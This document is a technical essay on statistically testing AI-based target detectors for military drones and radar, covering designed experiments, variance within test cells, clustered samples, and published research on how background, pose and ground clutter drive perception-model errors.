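The testers could report that the detector meets a 75% requirement without a net and fails it at dusk with a net, but that the result by day with a net is uncertain.

### Official examples and real trials

DOT&E publishes an example test plan for a guided weapon with a new infrared seeker. For targets on land, the response is the distance between the planned aim point and the point the seeker chooses. Terrain has four levels (desert, mountain, urban and coastal). The other three factors have two levels each: the orientation of the target's face, the target's contrast with the background, and the height of the sun. This makes 32 cells. Aircraft fly each cell three times without releasing the weapon, for a total of 96 runs. The planners calculated that, at 80% confidence,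 the test has more than 95% power to detect a main effect as large as the run-to-run spread, and more than 85% power for interactions between two factors.

The run list is weaker than those figures suggest. Every coastal and urban run is in high humidity and every mountain and desert run is in low humidity, so analysts could not separate the effect of humidity from that of terrain. The three runs in each cell are passes at the same target, so a single hangar represents all high-contrast horizontal targets on the coast. These passes measure how much the seeker's performance varies against that hangar, but not how much it varies between buildings. Jamming and other countermeasures are tested in 30 demonstration runs outside the main design.

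For moving ships, the same plan uses an 80-run D-optimal design. Its power to detect an effect twice the run-to-run spread is 99% for range and defences, 68% for ship type and 56% for the sun's height, which has five levels. The planners accepted the low power for ship type and sun height because earlier tests would add data.

In one example of model fitting, analysts pooled 392 firings of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, from developers' and operational tests and fitted a logistic regression of success on propellant charge and temperature. The success rate was 83% at ordinary temperatures, 78% in heat and 64% in cold, against a requirement of 80%. The gap between ordinary temperatures and heat could easily be due to chance. Larger charges lowered the success rate, though the two largest did not differ. DOT&E cautioned that the data did not come from a designed experiment. If engineers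 had fired most of the cold rounds before fixing some early fault, for example, the fault's effect would appear in the regression as an effect of cold.

In 2012 the Army tested an updated Apache helicopter against the older version, varying four factors: the aircraft, the type of mission, the light and support from a drone. It planned 32 missions and flew 28. A panel scored each from 1 to 5. The analysts found no detectable difference between the helicopters. Drone support had the clearest effect, but it was the opposite of what was expected. Five of the 15 missions with a drone were complete failures, and none of the others were. That effect was statistically significant at the 80% confidence level but not at 95%. The four factors together explained only 20% of the variation in scores. The analysts concluded that the scores depended on how well the pilots understood the situation around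 them, which the test had not included as a factor. They added the quality and timing of that understanding to the plan for the next test.

Results for a naval radar were very different. In 2011 a Navy laboratory went back to a 1996 trial with simulated targets to see what a designed experiment could have done. In a 32-run design, a four-term model built from the target's radar reflection, its altitude and jamming explained 95% of the variation in detection range. A larger, 192-run design gave 79%. Sea state had no significant effect, which made the analysts suspicious of the simulated sea clutter. Radar detection follows a known physical equation, while the outcome of a helicopter mission depends on people and an opponent.

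### What the method assumes

Gilmore's memorandum justifies the second-order model by the sparsity-of-effects principle, that "most systems are dominated by a few main effects and low-order interaction effects". For the drone, this means that no important failure requires three conditions at once, such as a net, dusk and woodland. The full 16-cell design lets testers check for such a failure among the listed levels, though they would detect only a large one. In the half fraction, each three-factor interaction is aliased with a main effect, so testers have to assume that the principle holds. The principle is a generalisation from experience with engineered systems, and whether it holds for trained networks is an empirical question.

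The model also assumes that performance changes smoothly between levels. A second-order curve can bend only once along each factor. If a detector works at 500, 1,000 and 1,500 metres but fails at 800 because vehicles of that apparent size were rare in its training images, a curve fitted to tests at those three distances would miss the failure. Background has no intermediate values, so the model cannot use results from open ground and a woodland edge to predict performance in a village street.

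Power and the other statistical measures are conditional on what Gilmore calls "the proper choice of the important factors and responses". Randomising the run order protects a test against unlisted conditions that change during the test, such as the wind, but not against those that stay constant, such as the model of tank when the range has only one.

Gilmore treated the search for failures as a separate goal. For software whose outcome is the same every time, he accepted designs that cover combinations of inputs to look for faults. He thought these designs were inappropriate in most cases for measuring how performance varies, because they have low statistical power. The drone's detector doesn't fit neatly into either case, because the network will usually give the same output for the same pixels, but no two passes over a vehicle produce the same pixels.

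He was firmest about extrapolation, writing that design of experiments "does not provide a 'magical' means to extrapolate data" into untested parts of the envelope. He wanted models validated against live data from the full range of conditions. The drone's envelope reaches two kilometres, but its test matrix stops at 1,500 metres. An analyst can still use the fitted equation to calculate a detection rate at 2,000 metres, but the test provides no support for the result.

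Carmakers face the same limit. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assessed a system that drives without supervision in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They use designed experiments together with field data, expert knowledge and simulation, but write that engineers can never be certain a pedestrian detector will meet its requirement "under any new combination of environmental factors". Part of their answer is the design of the car, which can use several sensors and brake when two out of three detect a pedestrian. In their simplified example, the three sensors miss none, one and two pedestrians respectively in 1,000 encounters, which supports a failure rate of about one in 90,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the whole system as a black box would take about 100,000 stops without a failure. This reduction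 in testing requires the sensors to fail independently, and it is not available to a drone with one camera.

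## What a short list of factors leaves out of an image

A model fitted to a designed experiment gives one detection rate for each cell, but the outcome also varies within cells. Testers can measure that variation and compare it with the differences between cells.

### Splitting the variation

Let c be the cell and u be everything else that affects the image: the individual vehicle and its angle, the texture of the ground, clutter (objects that resemble a target) and sensor noise. Together c and u determine the image, and the detector turns the image into an outcome Y, which is 1 if it marks the vehicle and 0 if it does not. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same image, so Y = h(c, u), where h is a fixed function. Chance enters through the u that the drone happens to meet. The detection rate in a cell is the average of h over u:

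p(c) = E[h(c, u) | c]

A standard identity, the law of total variance, then splits the variance of the outcome:

Var(Y) = Var[p(c)] + E[p(c)(1 − p(c))]

Var[p(c)] measures how much the rates differ between cells, and E[p(c)(1 − p(c))] is the average variance within them. For the invented detection rates, with the four conditions equally common, the split is:

| Condition | Detection rate | Squared distance from the mean rate | Variance within the cell |
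|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no net | 95% | 0.031 | 0.048 |
| Dusk, no net | 90% | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| Day, net | 85% | 0.006 | 0.128 |
| Dusk, net | 40% | 0.141 | 0.240 |
| Average | 77.5% | 0.048 | 0.126 |

The total variance is 0.174. Light and net account for 28% of it, even though the best and worst conditions are 55 points apart. The other 72% is variation within cells.

A test can still be useful when little of the variation in results is between cells. If the detector found 77.5% of vehicles in every condition, none of the variation would be between cells, and the predicted rate for each cell would still be right. When most of the variation is within cells, testers can predict the rate over many passes but not the result of one pass. A commander planning a week of flights needs the rate, but an operator looking at an empty screen wants to know about this pass.

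The split also doesn't show what causes the within-cell variance. Suppose two detectors each find half the vehicles in a cell. One has a 50% chance of detecting any vehicle on each pass. The other always detects one type of tank and never detects another. The within-cell variance is 0.25 for both. A second pass over the same vehicle raises the first detector's chance of finding it to 75%, but adds nothing for the second detector, whose detection rate in the field depends on which tanks the enemy has. If testers added tank type to their factors, all of the second detector's variance would move from within the cells to between them. The next section takes up the empirical question of how much of the variance named factors capture for real perception models.

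### Dimension and the error of an average

If a team flies n independent passes in a cell, the standard error of the measured detection rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which is never more than 0.5/√n. The size of the input does not appear in the formula. With 400 independent passes the standard error is at most 2.5 points, whether the sensor delivers 1,228,800 numbers or one. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 people is about as precise for a large country as for a large city.

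Dimension matters if testers want to predict the outcome for every possible input. They would then need test points close to each input, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of properties that vary. Twenty properties with two levels each make 1,048,576 combinations. If testers only want averages, the number of passes they need depends on how many separate averages they want, not on the number of pixels. Keeping the standard error in each of 16 cells to 5 percentage points or less takes 100 independent passes per cell, or 1,600 in total, which is expensive.

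Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that applied commercial computer vision to drone video, tested its models on images that the vendors had never seen. In 2019–20 an update to a fielded model lowered its scores on these tests, although every earlier update had raised them. According to the National Academies, the team tested again with more data, got the same result, and delayed the update although users needed it immediately. The team then learned that the vendor had lost several key data scientists and that their replacements had not tested the new version enough. The tests revealed the fault even though the images covered only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. However, comparing two versions is easier than predicting field performance, because both versions are tested on the same images and many of the sampling errors cancel out.

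### How much 160 frames are worth

The formula for the standard error assumes independent cases. Suppose the drone team has 160 frames, ten of each of 16 parked vehicles, and that the outcomes of two frames of the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.5. This means that half of the within-cell variance comes from things the ten frames share, such as the vehicle and the trees behind it. If one frame has variance σ², the sum of ten frames of one vehicle has variance

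10σ² + 10 × 9 × 0.5σ² = 55σ²

compared with 10σ² for ten independent frames. The variance is 5.5 times larger, so the 160 frames carry the information of 160/5.5, or about 29, independent frames. In general, m groups of k frames with correlation ρ are worth mk/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent frames.

| Vehicles | Frames of each | Total frames | Equivalent independent frames | Standard error at an 80% rate |
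|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1 | 160 | 160 | 3.2 points |
| 32 | 5 | 160 | 53 | 5.5 points |
| 16 | 10 | 160 | 29 | 7.4 points |
| 16 | 600 | 9,600 | 32 | 7.1 points |

Sixty times as much video of the same 16 vehicles adds the equivalent of three independent frames. However long the team films, the video can't provide more information than 16/0.5 = 32 independent frames. This assumes a correlation of 0.5 between frames of the same vehicle, which a real team would estimate by comparing the variation between vehicles with the variation between frames of one vehicle. The correlation between consecutive video frames is probably higher.

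Clustering reduces precision most when a factor varies only between groups. If eight of the vehicles appear by day and the other eight at dusk, the standard error of the difference is 14.8 points, compared with 6.3 for 160 independent passes. At 80% confidence and 80% power, the smallest detectable effect of dusk rises from 13 points to 31.

Correlation helps when a factor changes within each group. The team could photograph every vehicle five times with a net and five times without. The vehicle and its background are then the same on both sides of the comparison, and the standard error falls to about 4.5 points if a net has the same effect on every vehicle. If the effect varies, the 16 vehicles again limit the precision.

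### Factors were always a summary

No designed experiment has ever listed every factor that mattered. A radar trial might vary the target's altitude and the strength of its reflection, but the echo also depends on the target's exact angle, the waves below it and electrical noise in the receiver. Ronald Fisher developed much of the method in the 1920s for farm trials at Rothamsted in England, where the soil differed from plot to plot in ways he could not list. He assigned treatments to plots at random, so that good soil would not favour one treatment on average, and repeated each treatment to measure how much the soil mattered. In the Apache trial, the listed factors explained only 20% of the variation in mission scores, but the analysts still learned something from it.

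The National Academies committee supports much of this view. It wrote that the same basic systems engineering principles apply to AI as to earlier weapons. It noted that most AI models are deterministic and that their results vary because the data they receive are noisy, which is true of "all sensing systems". But it considered many AI models special because theory does not explain how they behave on noisy or corrupted data, and because they often fail in brittle and unintuitive ways.

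The summary of the committee's report lists non-deterministic behaviour and continual learning among the major differences between AI and other systems, but a later chapter explains that most current models do not learn in the field. The chapter's description better fits the drone's detector, which is a fixed network until its developer replaces it.

The defender is right that unlisted variation is not new. But unlike radar engineers, the drone's testers don't know even roughly which factors they can safely leave out, so the omissions can mislead them in several ways.

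### A different remainder in the field

A test measures the average of h(c, u) over the values of u on the range, which can differ from the average over the values of u in a campaign. Suppose that in daylight, with the tanks under camouflage nets, the detector finds 95% of one type of tank and 45% of another. If 80% of the test passes are over the first type, the measured rate is 85%. If only 20% of the enemy's tanks are of the first type, the rate in the field is 55%. More passes over the same mix of tanks would make the 85% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 55%.

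Testers can bound this error if they can set an upper limit on the share of field cases that the test didn't cover. Suppose 10% of the enemy's vehicles are of kinds that were not in the test, and the rest resemble the test vehicles, of which the detector found 85%. The detection rate in the field is then between 76.5%, if the detector misses all the new kinds, and 86.5%, if it finds them all. Justifying the 10% figure is harder than calculating this range.

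The National Academies committee considered it "a certainty" that deployed models will meet conditions missing from their training data. It also wrote that a model's scores on its own data are valid for operations only if those data represent the defined deployment conditions. Such data would still leave out conditions that nobody thought to define. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) similarly notes that results from controlled tests by contractors and developmental testers may not match performance in the field.

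The article recommends purpose-built datasets such as VEDAI, a set of aerial images showing small targets of diverse types against diverse backgrounds. This variety makes it less likely that a whole type of vehicle is missing. Average performance on the dataset can still differ from average performance in use, because a campaign has its own mix of targets and backgrounds. Testers who know that mix can weight the results to match it, as a later section explains.

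### Factors that move together with something unlisted

Suppose the crew has two tanks and leaves the net on the second one all week to save time. The measured effect of the net is then

effect of the net + difference between the tanks

If the detector finds the second tank ten percentage points less often, with or without a net, the whole gap between 95% and 85% by day could come from the tank rather than the net. Gilmore found the same kind of confounding in the Navy's rocket trials, but here the tank is not on the list of factors, so checking the test matrix would not reveal the problem.

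Random assignment solves this problem for the net but not for terrain. If the woodland edge on the range has dark, wet soil and the open ground is dry, randomizing the order of runs cannot separate the effect of trees from the effect of soil. The team needs several woodland sites and several open ones.

Hidden confounding is more likely to matter with a learned detector because the detector may rely on a cue that no engineer would have chosen. Vehicles that drive into position on a range leave fresh tracks in the grass. A detector that responds to the tracks would score well on every pass over a vehicle and correctly mark nothing on passes over undisturbed ground, but it might miss a tank parked on a road. To catch this, the testers would have to recognize tracks as a possible cue and fly some passes over tracks without vehicles and vehicles without tracks.

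### Jumps between the tested levels

The Pentagon office that oversees developers' tests, USD(R&E), notes that machine-learning systems often show "chaotic changes in response to small input variations". The model in a designed experiment describes averages, so it needs results to vary smoothly only on average, not on every image. Suppose the detector loses each vehicle abruptly at a distance that differs from scene to scene, spread evenly between 600 and 1,400 metres. The average detection rate still falls in a straight line, from 100% at 600 metres to zero at 1,400, and a simple model fits it well.

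The jump still appears after averaging if many scenes share it, as with the detector that fails at 800 metres. Suppose that detector misses every vehicle between 775 and 825 metres. If the team drew distances at random between 500 and 1,500 metres instead of using three fixed ones, about eight of 160 passes would fall in the gap. They would add only about six misses to the 32 expected at an 80% detection rate, so the overall average would look normal. But a plot of hits and misses against distance would show about eight misses in a row.

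If the effect of distance is a straight line, its standard error is about 1.7 times larger with random distances than when the team flies all its passes at the two ends. Testers who trust the physics to produce a straight line will choose the ends, while testers of a new network have more reason to spread the distances out.

### Rare failures inside a cell

If one vehicle in fifty has an unusual paint pattern that a detector always misses, ten passes in a cell will include no such vehicle 82% of the time. When one does appear, the testers see a single miss among the ordinary misses.

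Even if a system passes all n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, or 1.9% after 160 passes. To support a rate below one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 consecutive passes, which would take about ten years at eight a day. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) conclude in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is not enough where users need very high confidence, and that engineers must also understand the system thoroughly.

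The same arithmetic applies to a missile fuze, but its engineers can often explain from the design why a failure is rare, and sometimes rule it out. They can also combine parts that fail independently. A representative of the chip company NVIDIA told the National Academies committee that combining neural networks this way is unsafe, because two networks may fail for the same cause and testers may be unable to find such failures. If two networks each miss one vehicle in 1,000 and fail independently, both miss the same vehicle about once in a million vehicles. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, both miss about one vehicle in 10,000. The representative proposed instead pairing a network with rule-based software and letting a third module decide between them.

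A failure that is rare on the range may also become common in war. An enemy who discovers the paint pattern can put it on every vehicle, and the 2% miss rate becomes 100%. An average over ordinary vehicles does not measure that risk. The committee recommended dedicated red teams, which imitate an enemy and search for ways to make the model fail.

### Why officials call comprehensive testing infeasible

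The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components". It gives five reasons: model outputs are inherently unpredictable in practice, models are sensitive to small changes in input, some models are complex and opaque, models have high-dimensional parameter spaces, and outputs depend in complicated ways on the training data. It concludes that these factors and rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests.

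The number of parameters is the weakest of these reasons. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the guidebook notes that computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of them. The formula for the standard error of a detection rate includes neither the number of parameters nor the number of pixels. The number of parameters matters mainly because a large model can memorise its examples, which an independent test set guards against. Unpredictable outputs and sensitivity to small changes are also weaker reasons than they seem. Both add to the variance within cells, which testers can measure, and they mislead only when the same jump in output is common to many scenes.

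Opacity is a better reason, because it keeps testers from knowing which omitted properties are harmless. The dependence on training data is also a difficulty, though it could help testers. If they had the training images, they could count how many show each vehicle type and distance, then fly extra passes where examples were scarce. However, *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* points out that the Pentagon may not have access to the developer's data.

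The developmental test office gives a more convincing account on its website than in its guidebook. According to USD(R&E), testers can comprehensively test a system with very many possible states only if they can describe its performance envelope, so that they can interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond them. Machine learning has no underlying theory that would let them do so. Ballistics gave artillery testers such a theory, but the drone's testers have no equivalent. The office goes too far on extrapolation, which Gilmore did not accept even for conventional weapons. Even without a theory of the detector, an average from independent and representative cases is valid for the conditions the testers sampled.

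The National Academies committee called for "rigorous and comprehensive" testing of AI. It objected mainly that the Air Force's separate phases of developmental and operational testing do not suit models that developers keep retraining. Before the operational test office issued its 2024 manual on AI-enabled systems, one of its officials told the committee that the office's "tried-and-true" test designs were insufficient for fully testing such systems and that it did not yet have equally proven replacements.

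Frequent updates are a practical obstacle to flight testing. At eight passes a day, 160 passes take 20 days, so a team whose developer released a new version every month would spend most of its time on the range. It could instead replay recorded video through each new version, as the committee found developers of self-driving cars doing. Replay costs little and allows a direct comparison of versions, but the recordings contain only the vehicles and places the team has already filmed. Replay also cannot show what happens when a new version marks a vehicle earlier and the operator turns the drone towards it.

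## Experiments on how well named factors predict perception errors

To measure how much of a model's error a list of factors explains, researchers need images in which they know every factor's value. Computer graphics can supply these images, because the researchers set the viewing angle, background and lighting themselves. Most rendering experiments have tested classifiers, which only name the main object in an image, whereas the drone's detector also has to locate it. The classifiers were usually trained on ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

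### Turning the object

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, chose the 30 most realistic of about 100 purchased three-dimensional models of objects found in traffic, including a school bus and a fire truck. They tested Inception-v3, a Google classifier that labels 77% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. The classifier got 83% right from 36 ordinary views of each object, so the graphics alone did not make it fail. When the researchers rotated and moved the objects at random within the camera's view, its median accuracy across objects fell to 3.09%.

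That figure is a poor guide to errors on the road, because most random rotations leave a bus tilted or upside down. A second experiment is more useful. The researchers took 100 poses of each object that the classifier had labelled correctly, and gave one pose parameter 100 new random values while holding the other five constant. The medians across objects were:

| Parameter changed | Changes that led to a wrong label | Smallest change that did so |
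|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or back) | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll (tipping sideways) | 81% | 9.2° |

The problem is probably less severe for ordinary views than the last column suggests. The starting poses came from the random draws, so many of them may have been at the edge of a small region where the classifier worked.

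Images of the same object in the same light differed only in pose, so the six numbers describing the pose determined the answer. There was no within-cell variation, but a second-order model of performance would still fail because the correct answers were clustered in several separate ranges of angle. The drone's testers could add the direction a tank faces to their list of factors, but testing only two or three directions might not reveal the pattern.

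Alcorn and colleagues also tried to repair the fault by training another classifier, AlexNet, on images of the 30 objects in difficult poses. Its error rate on those objects in random poses fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but it was still 89.2% on seven other objects from the same categories. A developer who adds many views of the two tanks on the test range to the training data could likewise get a low error rate on those tanks and a high one on others of the same type.

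### Background, size and light

The same experiment used bright, medium and dark lighting. For the median object, accuracy in the best and worst light differed by 2.29 percentage points, but accuracy was near 3%, which left little room for a larger difference.

Light mattered much more in *PUG* (2023), a family of image sets that Meta's AI researchers and colleagues in Montreal rendered with a video-game engine. One set shows 724 objects from 151 ImageNet categories and varies one factor at a time, using 64 backgrounds, seven sizes, nine textures and seven light intensities. The researchers tested eleven models on it, and five appear below with their accuracy in percent.

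| Model | ImageNet photographs | Background varied | Size varied | Texture varied | Light varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 29.5 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 13.6 |
| Vision transformer (large) | 85.8 | 34.6 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 8.9 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 19.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 30.9 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 6.1 |
| CLIP (ViT-L14) | 72.8 | 33.0 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 4.3 |

Light gave the lowest accuracy for all eleven models. The effect of a factor depends on the levels that the testers choose, so the effect of light in one experiment may not predict its effect in another. The table also has no column for renders with nothing unusual changed, so part of each drop in accuracy from the first column could come from the switch from photographs to computer graphics. The set varies one factor at a time, so it cannot show interactions between factors.

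The researchers found no statistically significant correlation between the eleven models' accuracy on photographs and their accuracy on the renders. With so few models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.6 to be significant at 95% confidence. Still, the large vision transformer, which scored best on photographs, did worse than Swin on every factor except texture.

Another *PUG* set is a full factorial design of 215,040 images, crossing 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera orientations. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on 50 of the backgrounds until it labelled more than 99% of the training images correctly. Its accuracy on the other 14 backgrounds was 80%. The same animals appeared in both groups, so the background caused the errors. Accuracy fell much further when the network trained on only 30 backgrounds.

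### The contents of a coffee mug

In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built software that lets a tester combine changes to a rendered scene. They rendered 16 objects against 20 backgrounds and tested a ResNet-18 classifier on the images. Its average accuracy on a pier was a fifth of that in a factory yard. They also found an interaction between size and background. The classifier usually recognised an orange at twice its normal size, but failed at that size against one brightly lit mountain scene.

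Researchers tested a classifier on a coffee mug against 408 backgrounds. Accuracy was highest against skies and fields and lowest indoors and in cities, which is surprising because mugs are usually indoors. They then counted the edges in each background and found that the classifier made more mistakes on backgrounds with more edges. The drone's testers could measure edge counts in recorded video, and these might predict errors better than the terrain labels "open ground" and "woodland edge".

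A test planner is unlikely to list the contents of a mug as a factor, but they also affected the classifier's answers. Accuracy fell when the inside of the mug was visible, and the researchers suspected that the classifier relied on seeing coffee there. They filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier's answer stayed the same for all the mixtures in only 20.7% of the camera positions. One researcher went from suspicion to result in less than a day. A team on a test range would need far longer to find out whether crates on a tank's rear deck have a similar effect.

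The experiment used only one object per category, so the results describe one particular mug and one particular baseball. In simple poses on a white background, the classifier recognised the rendered mug 13.4% of the time, compared with 42.0% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs. For the baseball, the figures were 100% and 66.0%.

To check the simulation, Leclerc and colleagues picked ten rendered scenes for each of several real objects, five the classifier got right and five it got wrong. They rebuilt each scene in a real room and photographed it. In 85% of cases the classifier was either right in both versions or wrong in both, compared with the 50% expected if the simulation had no predictive value. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill than for the bowl and the mug, which is a reason for caution with vehicles.

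### Sixteen labels for 50,000 photographs

Rendering experiments give full control, but they can't show how often each condition causes errors in ordinary use. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) used real photographs instead. Trained annotators compared each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set with three typical pictures of the same category. One annotator per photograph marked which of sixteen factors, such as pose, background, colour and darkness, differed, and explained the choice in a few words. The researchers used the explanation to pick one main factor for each photograph.

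They then compared 2,200 models using a simple ratio:

error ratio = error rate on photographs with the factor / error rate on all photographs

A ratio of 1 means that the factor makes no difference. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the highest ratios, between 2.02 and 2.11, were for unusual texture, objects partly hidden by other objects, and unusual subtypes, such as a minivan in a category of cars. The model was robust to pose and brightness. Other models had much the same weaknesses, whatever their design or training method.

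The three factors with the highest error rates, about twice the usual rate, account for only about 4% of the model's errors because they are rare. One of them is the main factor in 949 of the 50,000 photographs, or about 2%, and the model gets about 310 of these wrong, out of roughly 8,000 errors in total. Most of the other errors occur in photographs that differ from the typical picture in ordinary ways, such as pose, background, colour or pattern, but the model labels most photographs of that kind correctly.

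Some apparent model errors are labeling errors. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that ImageNet's labels were least accurate for the same factors that gave the best models trouble. An annotator who is unsure about an unusual minivan may choose the wrong category, and a model that classifies it correctly is then scored as wrong.

### What radar classifiers learned from the ground

The military example predates modern neural networks. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from echoes that a moving aircraft collects, and it works day or night in any weather. In the 1990s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory produced MSTAR, a set of these pictures showing ten military vehicles, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Each picture is a small square containing one vehicle. MSTAR has been the main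 benchmark for recognising vehicles by radar for more than 25 years.

Under MSTAR's standard operating condition, researchers train a classifier on radar images taken at a depression angle (the angle at which the radar looks down) of 17° and test it on images taken at 15°. Neural networks reach about 99% accuracy under this condition. Under extended operating conditions, the training and test images differ more.

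Part of that accuracy comes from clutter, the radar echo from the ground around the vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint with public code, traces this finding to Schumacher and colleagues, who showed in 2004 and 2005 that several methods scored well by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared.

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole radar images, then blacked out the vehicle, its shadow or the surrounding ground clutter in the test images. The shadow mattered least. According to Shaya, accuracy fell from 98% to 33% without the clutter, almost as far as the 27% without the vehicle. Some of the drop may have come from the blacked-out areas themselves, because the network had never seen any in training.

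Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured the same thing with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The players are the target (T), the clutter (C) and the shadow (S). Let v be the network's score for the correct vehicle when it sees only some regions and faint noise replaces the others. The clutter's contribution is

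φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Each bracket is the gain from adding the clutter to a set of regions that the network already sees. The weights average over all the orders in which someone could add the three regions. The researchers applied this to eight networks, four of which were:

| Network | Clutter's share | Target's share | Shadow's share | Test accuracy |
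|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

The most accurate of the eight networks relied on the clutter most. One cause was brightness, because the ratio between the vehicle's echo and the ground's echo differed between vehicle types, and each type's ratio was similar in training and test pictures. Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter at random so that every type had the same range of ratios. The networks then relied less on the clutter, but large networks still used the texture of the ground.

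Shaya tested how much a network could learn from the ground alone. He covered the vehicle with a black square in both training and test pictures, so the square was not new to the network during testing. With only a 16-pixel border of ground visible, a modern network, ConvNeXt-Small, still identified 73.3% of the hidden vehicles, compared with 10% for guessing. This shows that the ground contains information that helps identify the vehicle, but not how much a network uses that information when the vehicle is visible. The masking and Shapley experiments are better evidence of that.

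### Why a balanced test would have passed them

Suppose an analyst tests one of these classifiers with a designed experiment on MSTAR's own pictures. She crosses the ten vehicle types with eight directions a vehicle can face, and the 3,203 test pictures give about 40 for each of the 80 cells. The classifier scores about 99% overall, she finds no large main effects or interactions, and she reports that performance is uniform across the envelope.

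Her model does not include the ground, and each vehicle type always appears on its own kind of ground. From her data, we can tell that the classifier separates the ten combinations of vehicle and ground, but not whether it uses the vehicle or the ground to do so.

Adding terrain to her factors would not have helped, because the scenes were all flat grassland and every picture would have had the same terrain level. Li and colleagues suggest that the height, density and water content of the plants changed the radar echo. More pictures from the same collection would not have helped either, because they would have repeated the same pairing of vehicle and ground.

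To find the fault, a tester has to break the pairing between vehicles and ground, most directly by parking every vehicle on several patches of ground. A cheaper way is to swap the backgrounds in the test pictures. When Geng and colleagues did this, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. Shaya recommends reporting accuracy with the vehicle hidden and accuracy with the background hidden alongside every headline figure, which takes two extra training runs. An operational tester who cannot retrain the developer's model could still show it pictures of empty ground from the range and check whether it reports vehicles.

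### New scenes and new angles

ATRNet-STAR, a newer benchmark meant to be harder, has 40 types of civilian vehicle, five scenes and four depression angles. In its standard split, Shaya's network reached 90.8% accuracy on whole pictures and 63.3% with the vehicle hidden, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The split assigns pictures to training and test at random, so near-identical views of the same vehicle on the same ground can be in both sets, which probably raises both accuracy figures.

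ATRNet-STAR also has an official test of a change of scene. Networks train on sandstone and bare soil and face a factory site, an urban area and woodland in the test. Accuracy was:

| What the network sees | New pictures from the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Hiding the background raised accuracy in new scenes by eight points, a small part of the 74-point fall, so the ground had been misleading the network. Some of the remaining loss could still come from the ground, because the "vehicle only" square is 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle's bounding box, at 45 by 45 pixels, fills only about a third of it. The vehicles' own echoes may also look different among buildings and trees, but this experiment did not isolate that effect.

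Shaya then varied the depression angle, a factor that any test plan would include. He gave every network the same number of training pictures and changed only the angles they came from. Mean accuracy was 57% when the test angle was 15° from the nearest training angle, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Spreading the same number of pictures over more training angles did not help. At a test angle of 45°, a network trained at 30° scored 71.0% and one trained at 15° scored 41.0%.

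Accuracy at 45° therefore depends on how far that angle is from the training data, which testers cannot calculate without the developer's records. Even this distance is only a rough guide, since accuracy at a 15° gap ranged from 37% to 73%, and steep views were the hardest.

Gaps in the training data also interact with the type of vehicle. In another experiment, 30 of the 40 types had training pictures at 60° and the other ten had pictures only at 15°. At 60°, the network identified 68.6% of the 30 types but only 9.0% of the other ten, and it assigned 89.5% of the pictures of those ten to one of the 30. When none of the types had training pictures at 60°, accuracy had been 22.4%. In a test with only the 30 types, the network would have appeared to work fairly well at that angle. The practical advice is to compute the gap for each candidate type and send the picture to a human analyst when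 the gap is large.

### Equal scores from different models

A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce several models that score equally well on test data from the same source as the training data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) presented this as a general problem in machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

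The radar results are similar. ConvNeXt-Small and SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, both scored 99.1% on MSTAR. They scored 90.8% and 91.3% on ATRNet-STAR's standard split, but 22.8% and 16.8% on the split that changes the scene. Shaya retrained both networks for each split, so these scores come from different trained models. He also warns against reading much into the ranking after the scene change, because the benchmark's creators found the opposite order, with 16.5% for ConvNeXt and 19.5% for SARATR-X. The training recipe can evidently change scores in new scenes by several points, whereas changing only the random seed changed them by less than one point.

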